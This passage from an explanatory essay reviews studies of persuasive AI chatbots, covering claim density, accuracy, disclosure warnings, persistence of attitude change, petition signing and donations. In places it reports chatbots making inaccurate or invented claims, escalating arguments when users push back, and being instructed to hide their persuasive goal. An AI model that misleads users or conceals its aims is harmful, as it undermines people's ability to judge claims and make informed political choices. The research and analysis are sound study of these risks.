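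She doesn't have to check everything, though. In the most persuasive 2025 conversations, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. If she picks three of them at random, the chance that at least one is inaccurate is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$$

Three checks take six minutes and have a two-in-three chance of showing a listener that the chatbot is unreliable, but they won't show which of the other claims are false. Doubting everything it said is then a decent defense. If she rejects only the claim she found to be false, she still accepts the others, which is Scott's "Yeah, but..." syndrome.

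Software can also reduce the work of checking claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check their chatbots' claims. A listener who pasted the conversation into a similar tool could get ratings for all 37 claims without searching herself. Some ratings would be wrong, but the imbalance between the effort of making claims and the effort of checking them would be much smaller. That imbalance is largest when a machine writes the claims and a person has to check them unaided.

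### How far the chatbots fit

Of Scott's four elements, the large number of claims carries over best to chatbots and the audience carries over worst.

The ordinary chatbot in the 2026 study made a claim for every 11 seconds of reading, which is enough for a Gish gallop. But the number of claims depends on the model as well as the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra made only 8.5 claims per conversation under the same information prompt, and someone who knows the subject could respond to most of those.

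A Gish gallop involves disregard for accuracy, which only partly fits claim-dense chatbots. In 2025, about four in five of their claims counted as accurate. Scott's later definition depends on whether the speaker minds being wrong, so it is hard to apply to a language model. The closest match is Stafford's comparison of the models' inaccuracy to bullshit in the philosophical sense, where a speaker chooses words for how they sound without caring whether they are true.

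The question is easier to ask about the people who deploy the chatbot. The 2025 researchers checked the claims after the conversations, and a campaign could run a similar check on each reply before sending it. If a campaign skips this check knowing that its chatbot invents statistics, it shows the same disregard for accuracy that Scott criticized. A campaign that removes the doubtful claims is closer to making a long, sound case, even if its chatbot still makes 30 claims.

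Time pressure is weaker in a chat than in a stage debate. The chatbot waits for a reply, and participants in the 2026 study could leave after the second turn. They could also scroll back, which a live audience cannot do with a speech. Scott (2004), in *Confronting Creationism*, recommends written debates on the internet as an alternative to stage debates because the written format has unlimited time and room for references.

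However, the experiments limited the time for checking, because the software ended a conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes. If checking a claim took two minutes, a listener who spent 70 seconds reading a reply and 30 seconds typing an answer could check only one claim in between, while each reply contained about six new ones. Outside an experiment she could check the claims and reply the next day, but most people probably wouldn't do that for a conversation about bus fares.

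Being able to ask questions also helps less than one might expect. On the radio, Scott could interrupt Gish and ask what else would have to be true if he were right, but she knew enough biology to judge his answer. A user who asks a chatbot for evidence gets it from the source she is trying to check. The chatbot may also argue more forcefully when challenged. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 management consultants in which language models responded to challenges by intensifying their arguments instead of reconsidering their analyses.

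The slow chatbot of 2026 gave short replies with long waits, which resembles the format of short turns that Scott wanted. Its smaller effect would be expected if the ordinary chatbot had been performing a Gish gallop. But people who used the slow chatbot also received fewer claims, which could explain its smaller effect even if the extra time to object made no difference.

Most of the experiments had no audience. In a live debate, a Gish gallop works on the people watching, who see the opponent fail to answer. In a private chat, the user is both opponent and audience, and she knows whether she skipped a claim because it convinced her or because she was tired of typing. She might still take her own silence as a sign that the chatbot is right, but this effect is weaker than that of losing in front of a crowd.

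A listener can also reject the chatbot's whole case in one sentence. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) quotes a participant in the conspiracy experiments who accused the chatbot of taking anything written down as the truth. That objection takes almost no effort and applies to every claim at once, so the asymmetry in effort favors the listener. But it works equally well against accurate claims, so it is a poor way to find out what is true.

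When people use a chatbot in a public argument, as they already do on social media, they have an audience. They can post a long reply full of statistics seconds after an opponent's comment, while the opponent needs much longer to check the claims and type an answer. Readers who scroll past the next day see only which claims went unanswered. Unless the opponent also uses a chatbot, such an exchange is much closer to Gish's debates than anything in the experiments.

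## Evidence that listeners are informed, and evidence that they are overwhelmed

A chatbot that changes someone's mind with 37 claims may have taught her something, or it may have given her more claims than she could examine. Her attitude rating goes up either way, so researchers need other measurements to tell the two apart.

A chatbot that makes many claims might persuade a listener by informing her, so that she weighs the claims and changes her mind because she knows more than before. Or it might overwhelm her by making claims faster than she can examine them, so that she gives way because there are so many.

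| | If listeners are informed | If listeners are overwhelmed |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of facts | rises | hardly rises, though they may feel they learned a lot |
| Counterarguing | they object where the claims are weak | they rarely object, because they have no attention to spare |
| Persistence | much of the change lasts | the change fades quickly |
| Accuracy | accurate claims persuade more than inaccurate ones | both persuade equally |
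| Warning that the chatbot wants to persuade | little changes, because the facts are the same | persuasion drops, because people stop going along with claims they never examined |

These predictions come from the simplest version of each explanation. A careful listener can still believe a well-made false claim, and a warning gives even a careful listener a reason to doubt, so no single row is enough to tell whether listeners are informed or overwhelmed.

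### Tested knowledge

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026), tested whether people learn from chatbots. They asked 1,147 UK residents to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each participant then researched two of these topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

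Doing research increased participants' belief in true statements and reduced their belief in false ones. In a statistical model, the gap between the two widened by 0.26 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that increase by 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13), and chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner.

Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance how small a difference they would treat as negligible, and the whole interval falls within that range. But the gain from doing any research was also small, and a difference of 0.13, which they would count as negligible, is half of that gain.

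Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found much the same in two nationally representative American experiments about crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, and about as much as people who used Google.

These experiments are good evidence that people can learn from chatbots. However, the participants were looking for information and asked their own questions, whereas a chatbot used for persuasion selects the information its listeners get.

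Luettgau and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to persuasion, with 1,711 people. They instructed GPT-4o either to support a randomly chosen view on the topic or to go along with whatever the user already believed. People learned about as much from these versions as from ordinary GPT-4o (difference 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12). In its summary of the study, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute takes this as a sign that chatbots leave people better informed even when told to be persuasive.

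That conclusion may be too strong. Because the software picked the side at random, the chatbot could have improved some people's beliefs and worsened others', and the two effects would cancel out in the average. The paper also doesn't report how many claims the chatbot made, so we can't tell whether the persuasive version gave people about as many facts as the chatbots in the persuasion experiments did.

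Those experiments were well suited to testing listeners' knowledge, but they instead measured attitudes and how much listeners felt they had learned.

### Why feeling informed is weaker evidence

Ratings of how much people learned follow persuasion closely. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the average learning rating correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support for a petition, across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation. The correlation can't show which came first, because being persuaded may itself make people feel they have learned.

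The ratings also depend on what people think of AI and how often they use it. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. Participants mostly agreed that they had gained a better understanding of politics, but those who liked AI reported larger gains. The odds of reporting a higher level of learning were 2.4 times as high for people who used chatbots every day as for those who rarely or never did. Daily users may be better at getting information out of a chatbot, or they may rate it more generously.

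People can feel that they have learned more and yet do worse when tested. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* compared GPT-4o with Google News in an experiment in India and elsewhere. GPT-4o users reported learning more but were worse at telling misinformation from accurate news. GPT-4o also retrieved less relevant and more controversial material, so the cause may be the material itself rather than how people reacted to it.

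This result conflicts with the gains that Luettgau and colleagues measured, perhaps because news changes daily, while the statements about climate or crime concerned settled facts that had probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

### What remains after one month and after ten

Researchers expected how long a change of opinion lasted to show how carefully people had thought. A listener who works out for herself that free buses would cost Northby little, because fares cover only a fifth of the costs, can reconstruct her opinion from that reason months later. Someone who was merely impressed by a long list of figures has no such reason to return to once the impression fades. In the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reached 2,782 people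 after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9).

At the follow-up, the AI's effect was still detectable and the human persuaders' was not. This can't show that the AI's effect is more persistent, because the human effect was smaller to begin with. If the human persuaders had kept 14% of their effect, as the AI did, about 1.0 point would have remained, which is well inside the interval for their follow-up effect.

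Together, the two studies suggest that most of the fading happens early. If 60% of whatever was left disappeared every month, the share remaining after five months would be

$$0.4^5 \approx 0.01$$

An effect of 12.9 points would then fall to about 0.1, below the bottom of the AI's interval. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but it fits a pattern in which much of the change disappears within weeks and a small part stays.

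The part of the persuasive effect that lasts is little evidence of careful thought. Someone can forget every figure and keep the opinion, or can later read news that supports it. A well-considered opinion can also fade for a good reason, such as hearing the other side. Careful listening should produce a longer-lasting effect than careless listening, but testing this requires a comparison group known to have listened carelessly. People who heard the human persuaders can't serve as that group, because nobody knows how carefully they listened.

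### A warning that halved the effect

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly assigned 1,500 UK adults to three groups, all of which talked with the same chatbot, running on GPT-5.6-terra. The first group saw no notice. The second saw a card and a banner labeling the chatbot as an AI. The third saw the same label and was also told that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and what those instructions were, including the order to hide its goal.

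| Notice | Average shift in attitude | Wrote an explicit disagreement in the chat | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points | 7.1% | 96.3% |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 7.5% | 95.6% |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 points | 15.5% | 95.2% |

Each shift is the change in people's ratings from before the conversation to after it. No group talked about an unrelated subject, so part of each shift may come from answering the same questions twice. The differences between groups don't have this problem.

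The AI label had almost no effect. After adjusting for initial attitudes, the labeled group differed from the unlabeled group by 0.06 points (90% interval −1.97 to 2.08). This makes sense because 98% of people who saw no label already knew they were talking to an AI.

Disclosing the intent and instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). About a fifth of the people who received the disclosure didn't recall it afterwards. If it worked only on those who recalled it, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points.

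People who saw the disclosure also reported more counterarguing, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. The score averages their ratings of three statements: that they had looked for flaws in the arguments, mentally argued against the chatbot, and thought of information that contradicted it.

This could explain the smaller shift, but participants answered these questions after giving their final attitude. Someone who had just reported being unmoved might remember arguing back more than she did. The warning may also have reduced persuasion in another way, such as by making people like the chatbot less (they rated it 5 points colder), with counterarguing as a side effect.

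The chat messages are a partial check, because people wrote them before rating the policy again. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched them for phrases such as "disagree" and "not convinced". People who had seen the disclosure were about twice as likely to use one as people who had seen no notice. They also wrote slightly more messages (3.4 compared with 3.0), but the difference is too small to explain the gap. Still, most people in every group used none of these phrases.

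The warned group objected more than the unwarned group, even though both faced the same chatbot and the warned group heard slightly more claims per conversation. Overwhelmed listeners should have no attention left for objecting, so at least some of the unwarned listeners could have objected and didn't. This suggests that they lacked suspicion more than capacity. However, this chatbot made only about 8.5 claims per conversation, and a listener facing 37 might have no attention left for objecting even after a warning.

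The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people were simply learning. The warned group heard claims that were about 95% accurate, and a fact about hospital waiting times is equally true whoever states it. If listeners had judged each fact on its merits, telling them about the chatbot's goal should have made little difference. The warned group also reported learning somewhat less.

Many listeners may also lack the knowledge to contradict a claim. On the counterarguing items, averaged across all three groups, people rated themselves 4.2 out of 7 on looking for flaws, which takes only effort, but about 3.5 on thinking of contradicting information.

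### Warnings that did less

In *Just the facts*, GPT-4 tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. Telling them openly that it wanted to persuade them had no clear effect. Belief fell by 1.8 points less with the warning, but the difference was statistically uncertain (95% interval from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more), and the data were about 6.5 times as likely if the warning made no difference as if it made one.

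The reduction without the warning was about 11 points, so halving it would mean a loss of about 5.5 points, which is just inside the interval. A loss as large as the one in the 2026 disclosure study is therefore unlikely, but the experiment can't quite rule it out.

The results might differ because people in the 2026 study read the chatbot's actual instructions and learned that it would conceal its purpose, which is more alarming than a statement that the AI will try to persuade them. Another possible reason is that conspiracy theories are mostly about facts. Evidence that a photograph is fake remains good evidence even if the person presenting it wants to change someone's mind. In a debate about tax policy, a listener has to worry more about what the speaker left out.

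In two studies with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that language models can sound confident and persuasive but aren't always accurate or balanced. The paper reports that the warning helps protect people, even though it didn't mention any particular chatbot's instructions. Resistance therefore doesn't seem to require knowing exactly what the chatbot has been told to do.

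### Accuracy and trust

At first sight, the accuracy test favors the hypothesis that listeners are overwhelmed, because listeners in the 2025 and 2026 experiments mostly failed to notice errors, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in a small experiment that assistants were no more persuasive when they argued for true answers than when they argued for false ones.

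However, assistants that had been helpful in earlier conversations were more persuasive than those that had been unhelpful. Judging a source by its past performance is a sensible way to handle claims one can't check, but it fails when a usually reliable source is wrong or when someone uses a chatbot for the first time.

How much misinformation a trusting listener picks up depends on the chatbot. In the 2026 disclosure study, 95.7% of the chatbot's claims counted as accurate, so it made about one inaccurate claim in every three conversations. Just over half of these inaccurate claims scored exactly 50, the cutoff. Under the same prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than ten inaccurate claims per conversation.

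Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that newer models may be able to give more information without losing as much accuracy, though they tested only one model, on issues chosen for being persuasive. Accuracy varied widely across models in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, so the improvement isn't general.

Learning from an accurate chatbot doesn't protect people from a later inaccurate one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking with an AI made people believe misinformation less but did not build lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones.

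### Cognitive load and too much information

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory, the limited capacity to keep information in mind. To evaluate a claim, a listener has to remember it while she recalls what she already knows and compares it with that knowledge. If the next claim arrives before she has finished, she must drop one of the claims.

In the elaboration likelihood model, overloading listeners helps a speaker with weak arguments, because people who can't think about a message produce fewer objections. But they also produce fewer thoughts in favor, so overloading hurts a speaker with strong arguments. The advertising research mentioned earlier shows the first effect, since readers busy memorizing a number were not skeptical of extra claims.

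If chatbots persuaded by overloading people, shorter replies with fewer claims should be less persuasive. *Just the facts* gives some evidence on this by testing a chatbot told to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. This chatbot wrote 588 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 for the ordinary chatbot, and made 17.7 claims, compared with 26.2. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 2.7 points more with the concise chatbot than with the ordinary one (95% interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more).

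Cutting the text in half didn't noticeably weaken the chatbot, but the test was not designed to separate the hypotheses. The shorter text, with 588 words and 17.7 claims, gave listeners less to read but was denser, at about 33 words per claim instead of 47. The expected loss from having fewer claims is also small. At 2.6 points per doubling, the rough figure calculated earlier for political attitudes, going from 26.2 claims to 17.7 would reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points, which is right at the edge of the interval.

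A more direct test would give people 5, 12 or 37 claims from a chatbot and then quiz them on what they remember. If they are taking the claims in, the number they remember should keep rising with the number they hear. If they are overloaded, recall should level off or fall while their attitudes keep shifting. Students in Chaiken's study remembered fewer than half of six short arguments, which suggests that recall would level off fairly early.

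### Real facts from one side

Both hypotheses could be true. A listener might learn many true facts from a chatbot and still end up with a worse picture of the issue, because the chatbot told her only the facts that supported its side.

Suppose there are 20 relevant facts about free buses in Northby, all true and equally important. A listener knows two in favor and two against, and a chatbot tells her eight more in favor. Her score on a quiz covering all 20 triples from 4 to 12, and 10 of the 12 facts she now knows, or 83%, support free buses.

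| | Share of facts in favor, among those she knew before | Among those she knows afterwards | Among all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts evenly divided (10 in favor, 10 against) | 50% | 83% | 50% |
| Facts mostly in favor (16 in favor, 4 against) | 50% | 83% | 80% |

If the facts are evenly divided, the chatbot has moved her away from the view she would hold if she knew everything, but if they mostly favor free buses, it has moved her close to that view. The conversation, her quiz score and her change of mind are the same in both cases, so researchers cannot distinguish them with a knowledge test or an attitude scale.

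This mixed account fits the warning result better than either of the simple ones. A listener who knows that the chatbot was told to support one side should expect it to produce eight favorable facts whatever the overall balance of evidence is. She therefore learns less about that balance from those facts than she would if they came from a neutral source. She can believe all of them and still be right to change her view less. An unwarned listener has less reason to make this correction, so she treats the chosen facts as if they were representative.

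The data can't show whether the warned participants reasoned like this or merely became hostile to the chatbot. A quiz on the facts it presented would help distinguish the two. Participants who discounted the chatbot's selection of facts should remember as many as the unwarned group but be persuaded less, while those who stopped listening should remember fewer.

The mixed account also makes a prediction that neither of the others does. If one person talks with a chatbot that supports free buses and a neighbor talks with one that opposes them, both should do better on a quiz about buses afterwards, but they should disagree more with each other. Researchers could test this by giving people a chatbot for each side in turn and seeing whether the second reverses the effect of the first. If it does, the problem is one-sidedness, and more information would help. If people stay with whichever side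 they heard first, the second set of facts came too late to inform them.

One-sidedness is more serious when a persuader makes many claims. A listener who hears 37 facts from a chatbot can come away thinking she has heard everything, whereas one who hears three from a canvasser knows there must be more to say.

### Compared with what

Whether any of this is harmful depends on what the listener would have heard otherwise. Ben Tappin, a lead author on the 2025 experiments, argues this at length in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* He compares the question to testing a drug, because a drug that looks useful next to a placebo can look useless next to an existing treatment.

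How well chatbots inform people depends on what they are compared with. People who use chatbots end up with beliefs that are more accurate than those of people who get no information, and about as accurate as those of people who search the web. Comparisons with texts written by experts, such as the UN's climate panel, give mixed results, and chatbots sometimes do worse. Most of these studies used versions of ChatGPT that are now a year or two old, and Tappin notes that newer models with web search may do better.

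Without a chatbot, though, most people would not have used search. In Luettgau and colleagues' survey of 2,499 UK adults after the 2024 election, 29% had relied on internet search for political information, compared with 54% for television and 36% for social media. A chatbot that matches a search engine could therefore be better or worse than the source it replaces for a typical voter.

Campaigns are the likely users of persuasive chatbots, so the alternative to a chatbot is usually an advertisement, a leaflet, a canvasser or no contact at all. Tappin points out that political ads are full of spin and selective facts. A listener who hears 30 mostly accurate claims in favor of free buses may be better informed than a neighbor whose only source is a slogan on a leaflet. She is worse off if she would otherwise have read the council's own budget report. If nobody would otherwise have contacted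 her, whether the chatbot left her better informed depends on how accurate and how one-sided its claims were.

This argument applies to the listener's position after the conversation, however she reached it. She could have been overwhelmed and still know more than the leaflet reader. The experiments on counterarguing and memory are still needed to find out how the conversation affected her thinking, which matters for deciding whether a warning, a length limit or an accuracy check would help her.

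Tappin sees the same gap in European law. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI techniques that lead people to a harmful decision they "would not have otherwise taken", but according to Tappin, neither the Act nor its guidelines define the alternative. It could be no contact with AI, a different version of the same chatbot, or whatever else the person might have read.

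## Petitions, donations and voluntary attention

The effects described so far are changes in how people rate a policy, but campaigns usually want people to sign a petition, give money or vote. Someone can rate free buses at 80 out of 100 without signing a petition for them. The experiments also paid people to take part, whereas a campaign has to get their attention.

### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a commercial model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, instructed to get them to sign a real organization's petition. Each experiment used eight petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, nuclear war and the treatment of mother pigs. A control group chatted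 about a neutral topic.

Afterwards, everyone could open a page and sign by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive the organization's emails. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. Signing takes little effort, but more than moving a slider.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people who had these conversations also gave the organization about 8 pence more of their bonus than the control group did.

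The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, it was 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies.

With so few averages, the estimates are imprecise. By the standard formula, the 95% intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so the second experiment can't rule out even a strong link. The information prompt provides better evidence.

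| | Change in support, experiment 1 | Signing, experiment 1 | Signing, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information prompt | +0.20 standard deviations | +12 points | +16.2 points |
| Other prompts | +0.07 standard deviations | +13 points | about +20 points |

In the second experiment, the information prompt was again among the best for changing attitudes, but it was the worst of the eight at getting people to sign. The best prompt for signing, at 23.7 points, let the model combine all the strategies. The next best prompts had the model help people plan when and how they would act (21.2 points) and lead them through a series of small commitments (20.6).

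The information prompt raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. In the first experiment, it did about as well as a set of randomly generated persuasion prompts. It did worse only than prompts based on research into getting people to act.

Even the weakest strategy produced more than two thirds of the increase in signing that the strongest did, so most of the effect didn't depend on which strategy the chatbot used. Every persuading chatbot told participants about the petition and tried to get them to sign it, which may explain much of the increase. The number of claims could therefore make less difference to signing than to attitudes, where some strategies had almost no effect.

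The learning ratings, which closely tracked support, didn't predict signing either. Their correlation with the effect on signing was −0.15 in the first experiment and −0.16 in the second.

Even for attitudes, the information prompt doesn't always increase persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested the prompt's exact wording on four models in August 2025 and compared it with a plain instruction to persuade. The figures are increases in the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

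| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 points | 15.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 points | 12.7 points |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the three small gains could be due to chance. The loss for GPT-4.1 is harder to explain that way. The 2025 experiments in *Science* averaged over many more issues, which may be one reason their results differ.

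### Why attitudes and signatures can come apart

The petition experiments changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who did. This can produce a correlation near zero between attitude change and signing.

Suppose 40 of 100 people in Northby support free buses and 60 oppose them. One chatbot gives the opponents enough good facts to raise their average rating of the policy from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale. The average across all 100 people rises by 0.6 points, but the opponents still oppose the policy, so none of them signs a petition for it. Another chatbot changes nobody's opinion but gets 15 of the supporters to sign by showing them where the petition is and asking them to sign immediately.

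Campaigners distinguish persuading opponents from mobilizing supporters. Facts are useful for persuasion because opponents may not have heard them. Supporters already have their reasons, so a reminder or a plan may help them more than another statistic.

Limited room at the top of the scale could produce the same pattern, but the researchers checked and concluded that it didn't explain the difference.

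The attitude experiments behind the claims finding are a reasonable guide for a campaign that wants to win over people who disagree. But a prompt chosen for its effect on attitudes may be a poor choice if the campaign wants its own side to turn up, donate or sign.

### Facts about what a donation achieves

A petition appeal can state facts about the issue, such as "Ridership rose by 30% in Eastby", or facts about what one more signature would do, such as "The council must debate any petition with 500 signatures, and this one has 470". Each example adds one to the claim count, but the second kind of fact, which researchers call impact-efficacy information, gives a supporter a reason to act today.

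The last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* concerned charitable donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about something non-political. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

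| | Increase in giving over the control group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.3 pence | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers | 6.6 pence | 1.5 to 11.6 |

The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who donated gave 12.9 pence more on average. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvasser conversations had a detectable effect on what they gave. The charity keeps the first donation, so an effect that fades can still be worthwhile.

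In the petition study, facts about impact beat facts about the issue by at most 4.4 points. One of its eight strategies was an impact-efficacy prompt, whose effect on signing must lie between the third-best result, 20.6 points, and the worst, 16.2. Donations may respond differently, but the donation experiment didn't test this, because it had no chatbot that gave facts about child poverty instead. The AI's success with impact facts therefore doesn't establish that the kind of information matters more for action than the amount.

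The study also didn't isolate the number of claims. The AI and the canvassers differed in their instructions, and probably in how much and how fast they wrote, as in the attitude experiments. Any of these differences could account for part of the 14.7-pence gap.

Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about. The largest gaps were in helping people plan to give (15.0 points out of 100) and building up commitment step by step (12.6). Giving facts about impact, the only approach in Claude's instructions, came third at 10.3. Claude may have used the other techniques anyway, or people who had decided to donate may have rated everything about the conversation more highly.

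The petition experiments compare prompts that differ in tone, structure and content, and their results are broken down by prompt rather than by number of claims. The information prompt greatly increased the number of claims in 2025, so it probably did here too. But a prompt that asks for small commitments may also lead a chatbot to cite many facts, and the combined prompt explicitly allowed this.

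A cleaner experiment would randomly assign both the kind and the number of facts. Each person would hear either three or 15 facts, about either child poverty or what a donation pays for. If the kind matters more than the number, three facts about what a donation pays for should raise more money than 15 about child poverty.

### Who would talk to it without being paid

A persuasive message has to reach someone before it can change their mind. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) studied how hard that is for a chatbot by buying ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with one about politics. The first ad offered no payment, and the second offered $1.

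| How people were recruited | Conversations with at least one message from the user | Cost per conversation | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid ad | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Ad offering $1 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | not applicable | $2.39 | $48 |

The ad offering $1 for a short chat reached 8,253 people. Of these, 102 (about 1.2%) wrote at least one message and 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two.

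The last column assumes a 5-point shift in support one month after each conversation, so the unpaid ad costs $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues estimate $100 for ordinary video ads and conclude that chatbots may be cheaper but are harder to scale. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports nearly the same range, $48 to $75, from the 2026 journal version.

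The comparison with video ads depends heavily on one assumption. People watch an ad more attentively in a survey than on YouTube, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of its effect would survive outside. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%. They left the chatbot's effect at 100%, although the people who came from Meta seemed less willing to engage than those on Prolific. With the median answer, the video ad would cost

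$$\frac{\$0.05}{0.05 \times 0.14} \approx \$7$$

per persuaded voter, since showing it once costs about five cents. The chatbot would then be about seven to ten times as expensive as the ad. The finding that few people accept the invitation doesn't depend on this assumption.

Their chatbots ran on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were about as persuasive as campaign videos. In the later *Benchmarking* experiments, newer models were more persuasive than such videos. On immigration, the models raised support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for the video. A more persuasive model increases the effect of each conversation but doesn't lead more people to start one.

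In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand points out that people must first engage with the bot, which the article calls "a high bar to clear". *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will keep consuming little political news even when AI is everywhere, which makes lasting changes in public opinion difficult.

Long replies full of facts require more attention than most people give to politics. In the two *Benchmarking* experiments, the typical participant typed 68 words and received 614 words from the chatbot in one experiment and 757 in the other. Someone who opens a chat from an ad can close it whenever she likes. If the chatbot makes about six claims per reply and she leaves after two replies, she receives about 12 claims instead of 37.

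A rough calculation shows what this means for a campaign deciding how many claims its chatbot should make. On the logarithmic curve fitted earlier, going from 37 claims to 74 raises the effect from 13.9 points to 16.5, or by 19%. If the longer replies drove away more than about 16% of the people who would otherwise have stayed, the campaign would lose more than it gained:

$$13.9 / 16.5 \approx 0.84$$

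The calculation assumes that people who leave early aren't persuaded at all, which is too pessimistic. It still suggests that getting people to start and stay in a conversation can matter more than adding facts. Getting twice as many people to talk would double the total effect.

*AI out-persuades expert humans* reports that political campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle and that some reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. Voters receive these texts without clicking on an ad, but they still have to read them and reply.

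### Chatbots that nobody told to persuade

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and nobody has to recruit them. If ordinary replies were as full of claims as the ones in the experiments, these people might receive claim-dense persuasion without any campaign.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasion techniques in everyday conversations. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general curiosity into opening questions. Language models then played both the user and the assistant in 6,000 conversations, some with an instruction to persuade and some without. Another model labeled the assistant's replies using a list of 40 techniques.

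When the models were not told to be persuasive, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of replies, compared with 22.6% of the human answers on Reddit. When told to be persuasive, the models appealed to logic slightly more often (77.4%) and encouraged users to reflect much less often (3.7%, down from about 21%).

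A label that applies to almost every reply does little to identify which replies are persuasive. For example, if someone asks why the sky is blue, a good explanation may count as an appeal to logic. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that finding a persuasion technique in a message doesn't mean the message persuades.

An appeal to logic also doesn't need a fact-checkable claim. The label closest to claim density is evidence-based persuasion, but it would apply equally to a reply with one statistic and a reply with ten. It ranked below encouragement, which was found in 19.6% of replies, so fewer than one reply in five seems to have relied on evidence in this sense. Models differed, and Claude Sonnet 4 relied on evidence more than average.

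The audit finds that everyday chatbots often argue from reasons and sometimes from evidence, but it does not show how many claims they make. It also used simulated users and did not measure anyone's attitudes. Researchers could run the 2025 claim extractor on ordinary conversations that real users agree to share. If the counts were close to those under the information prompt, a person could receive dozens of claims about a policy just by asking what it is. That person would be more likely to hear both sides than someone using a campaign's chatbot, because nobody would have told the everyday chatbot which side to take.
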